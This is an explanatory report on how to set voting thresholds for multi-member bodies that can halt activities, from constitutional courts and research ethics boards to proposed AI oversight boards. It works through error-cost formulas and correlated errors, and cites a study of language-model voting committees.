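# Voting thresholds for emergency halts by multi-member oversight bodies

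## What a halting threshold is and what it changes

Many institutions give a group, rather than one official, the power to stop something. A constitutional court can ban a political party, an ethics board can close a medical study, and under some proposals a board could order a company to pause the development of an AI system. A voting threshold sets how many members must agree before the stop takes effect. On 30 July 2008, six of the eleven judges on Turkey's Constitutional Court voted to close the country's governing party. Closure needed seven votes, so the party survived, though it lost half of its state funding for that year (Human Rights Watch 2008). The threshold affects how often the body acts, which mistakes it makes and how long its decisions last.

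### Votes out of members

The *halting threshold* is the number k of a body's n members who must vote for a halt before it takes effect. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use the same rule with acceptance in place of a halt. Their committees accept a proposal whenever at least k of n members approve it, and otherwise reject it.

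On a board of seven, a halting threshold of 1 lets any member halt the activity alone. A threshold of 4 requires a majority, and a threshold of 5 requires a *supermajority*, which means any threshold above a bare majority. A threshold of 7 requires unanimity, so any one member can prevent a halt by withholding a vote.

Courts already use voting thresholds both above and below a majority. *Supermajorities in Constitutional Courts* (Rivera León, 2024) compares ten jurisdictions with supermajority rules. It found that Czechoslovakia's constitutional court and Nebraska's supreme court both adopted a 5-of-7 requirement for striking down laws in 1920, with no sign that either debate influenced the other. Thresholds below a majority, called submajority rules, get less attention. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) includes the example of the US Supreme Court, which takes a case when four of its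 nine justices want to hear it.

The *blocking minority* is the smallest group whose refusal prevents the threshold from being met. Its size is n − k + 1. On the seven-member board with a threshold of 5, three refusals block a halt, because only four votes remain. Mexico's Supreme Court, as Rivera León described it, needed eight of its eleven votes to invalidate a law, so four judges could prevent it from doing so.

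A rule that gives only a fraction, such as "a majority", is incomplete because it doesn't specify the total to which the fraction applies. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, compares this to an unfinished multiplication. The total is usually either the full membership or the members who vote. A *full-membership count* fixes the number of votes needed regardless of attendance, so an absence works like a vote against. A *present-and-voting count* sets the number as a share of the members who take part. If two of the seven members are away, three vote to halt and two vote against, a majority rule halts the activity under a present-and-voting count but not under a full-membership count, which requires four votes. In this report, "5 of 7" means five votes on a full-membership count unless otherwise stated.

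### Two kinds of halt, two kinds of error

A *suspension* is a halt that the body can later lift and that leaves the entity in existence. A *dissolution* permanently ends the entity or its permission to operate. For example, a company that must stop training a model for sixty days is suspended, while a party that a court has struck from the register is dissolved, and its members would have to found a new one.

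A *wrongful halt* is one that an oversight body imposes when continuing would have been safe or lawful. A *missed halt* is a failure to halt when a halt was warranted. Both errors are defined by the facts about the activity, so a body can follow its procedure perfectly and still make either one. A missed halt is easier to detect because it may lead to an accident. After a wrongful halt, no one can observe whether the activity would have continued safely, so the body may never find out that it was wrong.

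Suspension and dissolution differ most in the damage they do when they are wrongful. The body can lift a wrongful suspension, so the entity loses only that time and whatever else the suspension takes from it in the meantime, but a later vote cannot simply restore what a wrongful dissolution destroyed. This is a reason to require more votes to dissolve than to suspend, though not a decisive one, because failing to halt an entity can also cause permanent harm.

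Raising the number of votes needed for a halt reduces unnecessary halts but increases missed ones. Li and Hai build on a model by the economists Sah and Stiglitz, in which an organisation that requires unanimity to approve a proposal rejects more proposals, both good and bad, than one that requires a single approval. Similarly, a 7-of-7 board will rarely halt a safe activity but will often fail to halt a dangerous one, and a 1-of-7 board has the opposite problem. The choice between them depends on how much harm each error does and how often it occurs, which the next section calculates.

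### When the vote fails

Every voting rule needs a *default outcome*, which is what happens when no option gets enough votes. A failed vote lets the activity continue if the rule requires votes to halt it, but stops the activity if the rule requires votes to continue. Two boards with the same members, evidence and "5 of 7" threshold in their charters can therefore reach opposite outcomes.

American research on human subjects works under the second kind of rule. Each institution has a review board that must re-examine a study at least once a year. According to guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, HHS (2010), issued before a revision of the regulations, a study that goes to a full meeting needs the approval of a majority of the members present to continue. The University of Louisville's *Continue a Study* page says that approval runs out at 11:59 p.m. on the expiry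 date. Enrolment, contact with participants and analysis of identifiable data must then all stop, unless the board finds that carrying on is in the best interest of individual subjects. This halt doesn't require a vote, so a cancelled meeting would be enough to cause it.

Converting approvals into refusals makes the two kinds of rule comparable. If continuing needs *a* approvals out of *n*, then *n* − *a* + 1 refusals stop the activity. When a board needs 5 of 7 approvals to continue, three members can stop the activity, since 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The high bar for continuing therefore produces a halting threshold below a majority. The table gives the conversion for the four settings above.

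| Votes needed to halt | Refusals that block the halt | Equivalent rule for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 7 must approve |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 of 7 must approve |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 3 of 7 must approve |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 1 of 7 must approve |

"3 of 7 to halt" and "5 of 7 to continue" are equivalent only when all seven members vote to halt or continue. Suppose two members are absent, four want to continue, and one wants to stop. Under the first rule the activity continues, because there is only one vote to halt. Under the second it stops, because there are only four votes to continue. When the threshold is based on full membership, an absence always favors the default outcome, so the choice of default matters more for a body whose members often miss meetings.

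The review boards show the same effect with a different vote count. When all members of a seven-member board are present, approval takes four votes, and four refusals stop the study. When only four attend, the minimum for a valid meeting, approval takes three votes, and two refusals stop the study. HHS also described a shortcut for minimal-risk research, in which a single experienced reviewer may approve continuation but may not disapprove it.

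Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn that too high a majority or quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) "could bias the board towards inaction". The effect of that inaction on the AI system depends on the default. If the company may release a model unless the board objects, inaction allows the release, but if the company needs the board's approval first, inaction prevents it.

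Some defaults fall between the two. Rivera León compares how several legal systems treat the same vote, a bare majority of judges against a statute. In the United States the statute falls. In Peru or the Czech Republic, where striking it down takes more votes, the court upholds it. Mexico's court would dismiss the case without upholding the statute, and in the Dominican Republic the case would stay pending until enough judges agreed. If an emergency board's decision is left pending, the activity must still either continue or stop while the members deliberate, so the drafter has to specify which.

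### How often a body halts, and how long its halts last

*Frequency* here means halts per case considered. A board that examines forty cases and halts two has a frequency of 5 per cent. Dividing by cases separates the effect of the voting rule from the effect of workload, though not completely, because the rule can also affect which cases reach the board. If staff know that a halt needs all seven votes on a seven-member board, they may stop bringing doubtful cases, leaving the stronger ones.

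If members vote as they did before, raising the threshold for a halt cannot make halts more frequent, because any case with five votes for a halt also has four. For example, a board might consider 100 cases with the following votes to halt: none in 50 cases, one in 20, two in 10, three in 8, four in 5, five in 4, six in 2 and seven in 1. A 1-of-7 rule would produce 50 halts, a 4-of-7 rule 12, a 5-of-7 rule 7, and unanimity 1. Raising the threshold from four to five removes the five halts that had only four votes. Some of those would have been wrongful halts, which the board now avoids, and the rest become missed halts.

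In 1823 a senator proposed that the US Supreme Court should need unanimity to strike down a law. Chief Justice John Marshall replied in a private letter, which Rivera León quotes, that judges are often absent or divided, and that near-unanimity is "what cannot often happen". He concluded that such a rule would leave the court unable to decide constitutional questions at all.

*Stability* means whether a halt survives later votes, changes of membership and appeals. A high threshold can make halts more stable by filtering out those with only a bare majority behind them. But once a halt has passed with, say, five votes, its survival depends on the rule for lifting it, not on the number of votes that was required to impose it.

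If a seven-member board has suspended an activity by five votes to two, the number of members who must change their minds to end the suspension depends on how many votes the rules require to continue or lift it.

- If four votes can lift it, two members must switch.
- If lifting takes five votes, three must switch.
- If the suspension expires unless five members renew it, one switch is enough.
- If renewal takes six votes, the suspension ends although nobody has switched.

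The last case is an *escalating threshold*, which rises each time the body extends a halt. All four cases could use the same halting threshold, 5 of 7, but the suspension could end at the first review or continue past several.

The risk of repeated halts and restarts is greatest when the halting threshold is low. If one member of seven can halt an activity and four can restart it, the other six can lift her halt at the next meeting, and she can reimpose it the next day. Vermeule disputes the common belief that such reversals make minority decisions unstable. He argues that other rules and norms can protect the decision, or that designers can reserve minority power for acts that are hard to reverse, such as publishing information. Because a suspension is reversible by definition, only the first remedy helps much. A rule that lets one member halt an activity therefore needs to protect the halt,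 for instance with a fixed period during which nobody can lift it.

New members can change the outcome of a vote even if no existing member changes their mind. The Dominican Republic's constitutional court replaces a third of its judges every three years, and Rivera León reports that new arrivals have often allowed stalled cases to reach the required number of votes. Similar turnover could supply the votes to lift a halt. Appeals let an outside body review the decision. Human Rights Watch counted nine Turkish party bans that had come before the European Court of Human Rights by 2008. The court found a violation in eight of them, so the majorities that had voted for the bans in Turkey did not determine its rulings.

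### Where the theory comes from

All the counts above take each member's vote as given. Jury and committee theory covers how members arrive at their votes, and later sections use three of its terms. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that members tend to make on the same cases, as when all seven rely on one faulty test report; five votes then provide much less evidence than five independent judgments would. *Informative voting* means voting according to one's own evidence, whatever the rule. *Strategic voting* means taking into account how the others must have voted for one's own vote to affect the result. Under a 7-of-7 rule, for example, a member's vote decides the result only if the other six have all voted to halt. A member who mildly doubts that a halt is needed may reason that six colleagues are unlikely to be wrong together, and vote for a halt that her own evidence does not support.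 If enough members reason this way, changing the threshold also changes how they vote, and the tally of 100 imaginary cases no longer predicts what the board would do.

Alongside this theory, lawyers and political scientists study voting rules in courts and legislatures. In *Five to Four*, Waldron (2014) found very little written on why courts decide by bare majority. Proposals for AI oversight boards are the newest and smallest of these literatures, and Schuett and colleagues list the majority, the quorum and the right to abstain among many design choices.

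## Setting the number of votes from the costs of the two errors

If missing a necessary halt does more harm than imposing an unnecessary one, a board should need fewer votes to halt. Economists who study committees have a formula for how many fewer, based on how reliable the members are, how often the cases before them warrant a halt, and the relative harm of the two errors.

### The rule for independent, equally able members

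Let p be the chance that a member votes to halt when a halt is warranted, and q the chance that she votes to halt when it isn't. Let r be the prior probability that a halt is warranted, meaning the probability before anyone votes. W is the cost of a wrongful halt and M the cost of a missed one. All members have the same p and q, they vote informatively, and their mistakes are independent. (Later sections drop the assumptions about informative voting and independence.)

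The cost of each error is the loss compared with the right decision in the same case. Suppose a sixty-day suspension costs a company $10 million in delay and, if the danger is real, prevents $210 million of harm. Imposing it needlessly costs $10 million. Failing to impose it when the danger is real costs $200 million, because the $210 million of harm occurs but the company avoids the $10 million delay. A missed halt is then 20 times as costly as a wrongful one.

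To find the best threshold, compare two neighbouring ones, k and k + 1. They produce different outcomes only when exactly k members vote to halt, since the lower threshold then halts the activity and the higher one lets it continue. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, use this comparison to explain their version of the rule. Requiring only k votes is the better choice if the missed halts it avoids would cost at least as much as the wrongful halts it adds:

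r × M × (chance of exactly k votes when a halt is warranted) ≥ (1 − r) × W × (chance of exactly k votes when it is not)

When a halt is warranted, the chance of exactly k votes is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), multiplied by the number of ways to choose k members out of n. When it isn't, q replaces p. The number of ways is the same on both sides, so it cancels, and rearranging gives the rule:

(p/q)^k × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(n − k) ≥ ((1 − r)/r) × (W/M)

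The best halting threshold is the smallest k that satisfies this inequality. The left side is an evidence ratio, the probability of exactly k votes to halt when a halt is warranted divided by the probability of k votes when it isn't. The right side is the minimum ratio that justifies a halt, which is high when warranted halts are rare or wrongful ones do a lot of harm. As long as p is greater than q, each extra vote to halt raises the evidence ratio by the same factor, so every larger k also satisfies the inequality. If even n votes don't satisfy it, the board should not halt based on its members' votes at all.

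When members disagree about the costs or the prior, Laslier and Weibull add up the members' expected losses from each error and use the two totals. They also set the prior after the members have received any shared evidence, such as testimony at a hearing. If all seven members have read the same accident report, the report's evidence belongs in r, and only what each member knows or judges separately belongs in p and q.

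### A board of seven

Suppose that 5 per cent of cases warrant a halt, and that each member of a seven-member board votes to halt in 70 per cent of warranted cases and 20 per cent of unwarranted ones. Each vote to halt multiplies the evidence ratio by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Changing one refusal into a vote to halt therefore multiplies the ratio by about 9.3.

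The prior odds against a halt are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If the two errors cost the same, the bar is 19. Four votes give a ratio of 7.9, which is too low, and five give 74, so the best threshold is 5 of 7. Other costs move the bar:

- If a missed halt is 20 times as costly, the bar falls to 0.95 and four votes are enough.
- If it is 100 times as costly, the bar is 0.19 and three votes are enough.
- If a wrongful halt is 10 times as costly, as it might be for a dissolution, the bar is 190 and the board needs six.

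The table gives the evidence ratio for each number of votes and what happens when the board adopts that number as its threshold.

| Votes needed (of 7) | Evidence ratio at exactly that many votes | Chance of a halt when warranted | Chance of a halt when not warranted | Chance of any halt per case | Share of halts that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | over 99.9% | 79.0% | 80.1% | 94% |
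| 2 | 0.09 | 99.6% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 97.1% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 74% |
| 4 | 7.9 | 87.4% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 42% |
| 5 | 74 | 64.7% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 12% |
| 6 | 689 | 32.9% | 0.04% | 1.7% | 2% |
| 7 | 6,434 | 8.2% | 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Over 1,000 cases, lowering the threshold from five to four produces about 11 more justified halts and 27 more wrongful ones. That is 2.4 wrongful halts for each missed halt avoided, so the change is worth making only if a missed halt is at least 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful one. Lowering the threshold again, from four to three, adds about 22 wrongful halts for each missed halt avoided.

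Unanimity is rarely the right rule for this board. It misses 92 per cent of the cases that warrant a halt, and it is the best rule only when a wrongful halt is about 36 to 339 times as bad as a missed one. A dissolution could conceivably fall in that range. A wrongful dissolution may do permanent damage, which raises the ratio of W to M. If the board can suspend an activity first, the ratio rises further, because the suspension already contains much of the danger and failing to dissolve then does less harm.

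At a threshold of four votes, about 42 per cent of the board's halts are wrongful, even though it halts only 3.3 per cent of the activities that should continue, because warranted cases are rare. Of 1,000 cases, 50 warrant a halt, and the board halts an average of 43.7 of them. It also halts 3.3 per cent of the other 950, which adds an average of 31.7 wrongful halts.

The share of halts that turn out to be wrongful is a poor measure of whether a threshold is too low, unless an auditor also counts the halts that the board missed. Nearly half of this board's halts were mistakes, and raising the threshold to five would reduce that share to 12 per cent. But missed halts would rise from 6.3 to 17.6 per 1,000 cases. If a missed halt is 20 times as costly as a wrongful one, the total cost of errors would more than double, from the equivalent of 158 wrongful halts to 357.

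### Where the rule comes from, and what size does to it

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived a rule of this kind for committees that accept or reject investment projects. Their model fits an oversight board if accepting a project means halting an activity and a good project is a warranted halt. The best number of votes is then above a simple majority if the bar is higher than 1 and members are more likely to vote for an unwarranted halt than against a warranted one. It is below a majority if both conditions are reversed. If the bar is exactly 1 and the two mistakes are equally likely, a simple majority is best.

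For the board of seven with equal costs, these conditions conflict. The bar of 19 favours a high threshold, but the members' error rates favour a low one, because members miss 30 per cent of warranted halts and raise false alarms in only 20 per cent of the other cases. The general result doesn't settle which effect is stronger, so a drafter has to calculate the threshold.

Sah and Stiglitz compared committees with two other kinds of organisation. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, starting from the lowest. In a polyarchy, any one member can accept a project alone. These produce the same decisions as committees with thresholds of n and 1, but use less of the members' time. If q is 0.2, seven reviewers who examine a case in turn and stop at the first refusal would need on average 1.25 reviews for each unwarranted case, while a committee of seven always needs seven. An emergency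 body might value that saving, but a chain of seven approvals would still miss 92 per cent of warranted halts.

In an earlier working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged that polyarchies do better under the more plausible conditions. Their judgement concerns firms choosing projects, and it doesn't carry over to a board that can halt an activity on one vote when only 5 per cent of cases warrant a halt. Under a one-vote rule, the board of seven would halt 79 per cent of the activities that should continue.

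Sah and Stiglitz found that a larger committee should require more votes, but that the number should grow more slowly than the committee. With p, q and r as before and equal costs, the formula gives thresholds of 3 of 3, 4 of 5, 5 of 7, 6 of 9, 8 of 15 and 11 of 21. The required share falls from all members to just over half. A body of 101 would need 46 votes, which is less than a majority.

A charter that sets the threshold as a fixed fraction therefore becomes stricter as the body grows. Two-thirds of seven members, rounded up, is five, which is the best number in this example. Two-thirds of 21 is 14, which gives an evidence ratio of about 43,000, although the required ratio is still 19. A drafter who expects the body to grow should recalculate the number of votes instead of keeping the fraction.

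Laslier and Weibull proved that as a body grows very large, the best threshold, as a share of votes, approaches a limit that depends only on the members' accuracy, not on costs or priors. For members who are right 70 per cent of the time in one kind of case and 80 per cent in the other, the limit is 44 per cent. Costs and priors stop mattering because the evidence from many independent votes is nearly always overwhelming in one direction, so the exact threshold hardly affects the outcome. Boards with emergency powers are usually too small for this result to help. For a committee of seven with the same accuracies, Laslier and Weibull calculated that a 35 per cent increase in the weight on one error was enough to lower the best threshold from four votes to three.

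### Members whose reliability differs

*Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) gives a formal justification for supermajorities. In its model, members share the same goals but judge the facts differently, and the best supermajority threshold depends on members' ability, the size of the body and a prior bias in favour of the status quo. For a board deciding on halts, that bias would correspond to the high odds that an activity should continue.

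The number of votes needed depends on how often members miss real dangers and how often they see dangers that aren't there. Suppose members of the seven-person board still catch 70 per cent of warranted cases but raise false alarms in 30 per cent of the others, up from 20. The evidence ratio then depends only on the margin of votes, because each vote to halt cancels one refusal. A vote of five to two gives a ratio of about 13, below the 19 required when the two errors have equal costs, so the board would need six votes instead of five.

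The case for simple majority assumes that each state of the world has a prior probability of one half, that each member is equally good at recognising either state, and that a correct decision brings the same benefit in both, as Ben-Yashar and Danziger explain in *Symmetric and Asymmetric Committees* (2011). The first and third conditions probably do not hold for an emergency board. Ben-Yashar and Danziger point to Ruth Ben-Yashar and Shmuel Nitzan's *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1997) as one of the more general models, which do not require this symmetry.

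When members differ in ability, equal votes waste information. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (2007), observe that if every member votes according to their own information, the best rule weights each vote by the member's competence and calls a halt when the total passes a threshold. A board could adopt this rule only if it could measure competence and its members would accept unequal votes. For rare emergencies, the record will seldom be long enough to measure competence.

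Even equally competent members can be more certain in some cases than in others. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014) proved in *When Is Voting Optimal?* that a weighted supermajority rule makes the best use of what members know only if each member's estimate of the probability can take no more than two values. Real members have many degrees of confidence, but a member who is 51 per cent sure casts the same vote as one who is 99 per cent sure.

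The alternative is to have each member report a probability and to combine the reports by multiplication. Suppose two members of the board of seven have each found evidence that multiplies the odds that a halt is warranted by 100, while the other five have each found weak evidence against a halt, with a ratio of 0.8. The combined ratio is about 3,300, far above the bar of 19, but a vote would fail by two to five. Now suppose five members lean weakly towards a halt, with ratios of 1.2, and two lean weakly against, with ratios of 0.8. The vote would pass by five to two, even though the combined ratio is only 1.6.

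In one of Ben-Yashar and Danziger's examples, where each member receives three separate signals, six members who pool their probabilities are more likely to be right than seven who vote by simple majority. Ballots with more than two options recover some of the information lost in a yes-or-no vote. If members may also abstain, a weighted count can be fully efficient when there are three levels of confidence. Options such as "strongly" and "weakly" in favour would accommodate more levels.

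These results assume that members report truthfully and that their evidence is independent. If seven reports all rest on the same test result, multiplying them counts that result seven times and makes the board far too confident. A counted vote limits the damage one exaggerated estimate can do, which is a reason to have members state their probabilities first and then make the final decision by vote.

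### When votes express interests

The formula treats a vote as evidence about a fact. The case for simple majority is stronger on bodies whose members vote for what suits them or the groups they represent. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae showed that majority rule is best when each winner gains as much as each loser loses, because siding with the larger group then produces the greater total benefit.

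*Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule for setting the number of votes when the two sides have unequal stakes. In a group of n members, if supporters of a change gain G each on average and opponents lose L each, the number of votes needed to make the change is n × L/(L + G), rounded up. In a group of five where supporters gain €2 and opponents lose €5, this is 25/7, which rounds up to four. Three votes are too few because the supporters would gain €6 in total while the two opponents lost €10. With four votes, the total gain of €8 exceeds the one opponent's loss of €5.

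This rule doesn't depend on how likely people are to end up as losers, because the vote itself shows how many there are. The error-cost formula does depend on the prior probability that a halt is warranted, because votes are only fallible evidence of that. A drafter therefore has to decide whether members will be voting on their own interests or judging the evidence. A panel of engineers judging whether a reactor is safe should use the error-cost formula. If seats belong to companies that gain or lose from the halt, members will vote on their interests as well as the evidence, and neither formula fits exactly.

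Grüner and colleagues tested whether people can choose such numbers without being told the rule. In Nuremberg in 2015, 130 participants saw 21 lists of possible gains and losses from a change. For each list, before learning whether they would gain or lose, they chose how many votes a group of five should need to adopt the change. The experimenters then picked three of the lists, drew each person's gain or loss, and had the groups vote for real money, using the number of votes that one randomly selected member had chosen.

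Participants moved the threshold in the right direction, but by less than half as much as they should have. Only 34 per cent of the choices were optimal. If everyone had voted according to their own stake, the chosen rules would have secured 63 per cent of the achievable benefit, compared with about 59 per cent from simple majority every time. Most of the loss came from the 16 per cent of choices that gave extra protection to the wrong side. One participant chose correctly on all 21 lists and said afterwards that they had calculated the answer from the average gains and losses.

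Participants also demanded more votes when losses became more likely, though this should have made no difference. With gains and losses both fixed at €2.50, they asked for an average of 2.4 votes when gains were twice as likely as losses, and 3.7 when losses were twice as likely as gains. The best answer was three in both cases. This mistake is less worrying for oversight bodies, because adjusting the threshold to the odds would be correct on a board that judges facts. The weak response to unequal stakes is more worrying, because drafters for such a board must also turn a cost ratio into a number of votes. The experiment is a reason to calculate that number, even from rough estimates, before negotiating over it.

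### When the inputs are uncertain

A drafter will rarely know r or the cost ratio with any precision. On the board of seven, multiplying the bar by 9.3 raises the best threshold by one vote, so a drafter who knows the bar only to within a factor of 100 is uncertain about the best threshold by about two votes. The next table gives the best threshold for several combinations of r and the cost ratio, with p at 0.7 and q at 0.2.

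| Share of cases that warrant a halt | Wrongful halt 10 times as costly | Equal costs | Missed halt 20 times as costly | Missed halt 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The value of r in the first column depends partly on who chooses the cases the board sees. A board that reviews every routine test will find that few warrant a halt, while one that hears only cases that staff have flagged may find that many do. Better screening therefore lowers the number of votes the board should require. A serious accident can also raise r from 5 per cent to 50 per cent overnight, and a charter could allow for this by setting a lower threshold after specified events.

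When costs are uncertain, the expected cost of errors depends on the average estimate, which can differ greatly from the middle one. Suppose a drafter thinks it equally likely that a missed halt is as costly as a wrongful one, 20 times as costly or 100 times as costly. The formula gives a threshold of four for the middle estimate, but three for the average, which is about 40 times. A small chance of catastrophic harm from a missed halt can therefore lower the best threshold, even if the most likely harm is modest. Likewise, a small chance of catastrophic harm from a wrongful halt can raise it.

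Overestimating the members is at least as serious a mistake. Suppose they vote to halt in 60 per cent of warranted cases and 40 per cent of unwarranted ones. Even a unanimous vote of all seven would give an evidence ratio of only 17, which would not justify a halt because the bar is 19 with equal costs and a 5 per cent prior. If a missed halt were 100 times as costly as an unwarranted one, two votes would be enough. With members this unreliable, the result depends almost entirely on the drafter's assumptions about costs, and improving the evidence that members receive would do more good than adjusting the threshold.

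### Whether supermajority numbers are arbitrary

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg has objected that legislatures choose supermajority thresholds arbitrarily, by bargaining or just picking a number. In her view, simple majority and unanimity have clearer philosophical justifications. Rivera León considers whether the objection also applies to constitutional courts, and his history of their rules gives it a good deal of support.

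Czechoslovakia's drafters first wanted to require unanimity for striking down laws. They feared that the judge from one region, Carpathian Ruthenia, might block every decision about that region's legislation, so they settled on five of seven, without explaining why they rejected six. In Mexico, the president proposed nine of eleven judges, the Senate reduced it to eight, and the Chamber of Deputies called that number "adequate". The modern Czech Republic justified nine of fifteen on the grounds that the number should be neither too small nor too large, which applies equally to ten. Most of the jurisdictions that Rivera León studied gave no reason for their number.

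The legal scholar Evan Caminker replies that many other constitutional rules are open to the same criticism. Rivera León adds that nobody can show why the voting age should be 18 rather than 17 years and 10 months. This is a fair defence of setting a number without proof, but it doesn't help a drafter choose between five and six votes.

The error-cost formula helps because it doesn't require precise inputs. On the board of seven with a 5 per cent prior, five votes is the best threshold whenever a missed halt is between about 0.25 and 2.4 times as costly as a wrongful one. A drafter who chooses five can defend that range without defending an exact figure, and critics can say which input they dispute. The formula also removes the special status of simple majority for bodies that judge facts. Four votes is best when a missed halt is between 2.4 and about 22 times as costly, and outside that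 range it needs as much justification as any other number.

Rivera León suggests other ways to choose a non-arbitrary number. A court could require one vote more than a majority, to end decisions by a single vote. It could use the threshold for amending the constitution, which in the Czech Republic is three-fifths, the same share as nine of fifteen judges. Where judges' terms are staggered, designers could set the number so that the judges appointed during one political term cannot form a blocking minority. The first two methods give a definite number without considering how much harm each error does. The third addresses the risk that members might vote together for political reasons, which the formula leaves out because it treats members as independent.

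Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, writing about American courts that review government agencies, propose adjusting the threshold in light of experience. This suits a court with hundreds of cases better than an emergency board. If the board of seven considered 40 cases a year, about two would warrant a halt. Over ten years it would face around 20 such cases and halt about 13 of them under a threshold of five, or 17 under a threshold of four. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The board would also lack a reliable count of its wrongful halts, which often go undetected.

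## Correcting the number when members make the same mistakes

The error-cost formula assumes that members make mistakes independently. Members who read the same briefing, trained in the same field or rely on the same test make correlated errors. If all seven make the same mistake, even a 7-of-7 rule will not prevent the wrong decision.

### One report, seven votes

Each member of the board of seven votes to halt in 70 per cent of warranted cases and 20 per cent of unwarranted ones. Suppose all seven follow one shared signal, such as a contractor's test report, in 30 per cent of cases and judge independently in the rest. The signal would be as reliable as a single member.

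| Votes needed (of 7) | Chance of a halt when warranted | Chance of a halt when not warranted | Evidence ratio at exactly that many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.0% | 16.4% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 8.3% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 66.3% | 6.3% | 74 |
| 6 | 44.1% | 6.0% | 689 |
| 7 | 26.8% | 6.0% | 4.5 |

Raising the threshold from four votes to six cuts wrongful halts only from 8.3 to 6.0 per cent of unwarranted cases, while justified halts fall from 82 to 44 per cent of warranted ones. If the members had been independent, the same change would have nearly eliminated wrongful halts. But members follow a shared signal in 30 per cent of unwarranted cases, and the signal is wrong in 20 per cent of those, so 6 per cent of unwarranted cases end in a wrongful halt that no threshold can prevent.

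Shared mistakes can decide whether the board should have the power to halt at all. If 5 per cent of cases warrant a halt and the two errors are equally bad, five votes is still the best threshold, and over 1,000 cases it produces about 17 missed halts and 60 wrongful ones. A board that never halted anything would do better, since its only errors would be the 50 missed halts. Halting by vote becomes worthwhile only if a missed halt is at least 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful one. Thresholds of six and seven are never best for this board, because whenever wrongful halts are harmful enough to justify them, never halting is better still.

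### Partly shared judgement

Members usually share some of their reasoning and differ in the rest. Li and Hai represent this with a one-factor model, in which each member forms a score:

score = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × E

All members share the component C, while E is specific to each member. Both come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A member votes to halt if her score falls below a cut-off, which is set so that she votes to halt as often as her p or q requires. ρ (rho) is the latent error correlation. Members err independently when ρ is 0, and equally able members all vote the same way when it is 1.

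Adding members averages out the E terms but leaves C untouched, so some error remains however large the body. For an infinitely large body deciding by majority, it is:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here p is the chance that one member is right, Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.58, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84, and dividing by √0.58 gives about 1.11. The remaining error is about 13 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single member. If the members were equally accurate but independent, their combined error would approach zero.

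The model also changes the best threshold. With ρ at 0.58 in both kinds of case, the evidence ratio for the board of seven rises slowly: 1.1 for three votes, 1.8 for four, 3.0 for five, 5.5 for six and 15 for seven. The next table compares the best thresholds when 5 per cent of cases warrant a halt.

| Cost of a missed halt relative to a wrongful one | Evidence ratio required | Best threshold, independent members | Best threshold, ρ = 0.58 |
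|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19 | 5 | None: do not halt on votes |
| 5 times | 3.8 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 times | 1.9 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 times | 0.95 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 times | 0.19 | 3 | 1 |

When members make the same mistakes, their votes carry less information, so the decision should depend more on the prior and on the harm from each kind of error. In this model, that raises the threshold when the required evidence ratio is high and lowers it when the ratio is low. Requiring more votes is therefore the wrong response for a board mainly worried about missed halts.

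The same is true of very large bodies, where the best threshold now depends on how harmful each error is instead of always settling at 44 per cent. With ρ at 0.58, Li and Hai's formulas give a threshold of 95 per cent when the two errors are equally harmful, 39 per cent when a missed halt is 20 times as harmful, and 9 per cent when it is 100 times as harmful.

The best threshold depends on the pattern of shared mistakes as well as their amount. The correlation between any two members' votes is 0.30 in the contractor's-report example and between 0.35 and 0.38 in the one-factor example, yet when a missed halt is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary one, the best thresholds are three and one respectively. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Serguei Kaniovski with the general finding, from 2010, that dependence structures with identical pairwise correlations can give very different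 majority accuracies. A drafter who knows only that members "often agree" therefore can't calculate a corrected threshold.

### What language models' votes add

Li and Hai tested their model on 28 language models, which voted to approve or reject items whose correct answers were known. The language models checked 400 factual claims against evidence, 400 solutions to mathematics problems, 357 short programs and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each voted four times on every item, for a total of 174,384 votes. Pairs of openly available models from different families had average latent correlations of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Repeated votes by the same model were nearly identical, so a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote.

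To test thresholds, Li and Hai estimated accuracy and correlation on half the items and measured loss on the other half. Loss was the share of good items rejected plus the share of bad items accepted, with the second share weighted by a required evidence ratio between 0.25 and 4. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 under simple majority. It fell to 52.50 when they based each threshold on the relative weight of the two errors and assumed independence, and to 50.77 when they also modelled the correlations. Modelling the correlations changed the threshold in 40.9 per cent of cases.

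Accounting for costs therefore produced about 82 per cent of the improvement over simple majority, and accounting for correlation produced the rest. A drafter who can estimate costs but has no data on shared errors can still get most of the benefit, at least within the range tested. Emergency boards may fall outside that range. The equal-cost board above needs an evidence ratio of 19, and at that ratio a correlation of 0.58 changes the threshold from five votes to never halting, whatever the vote.

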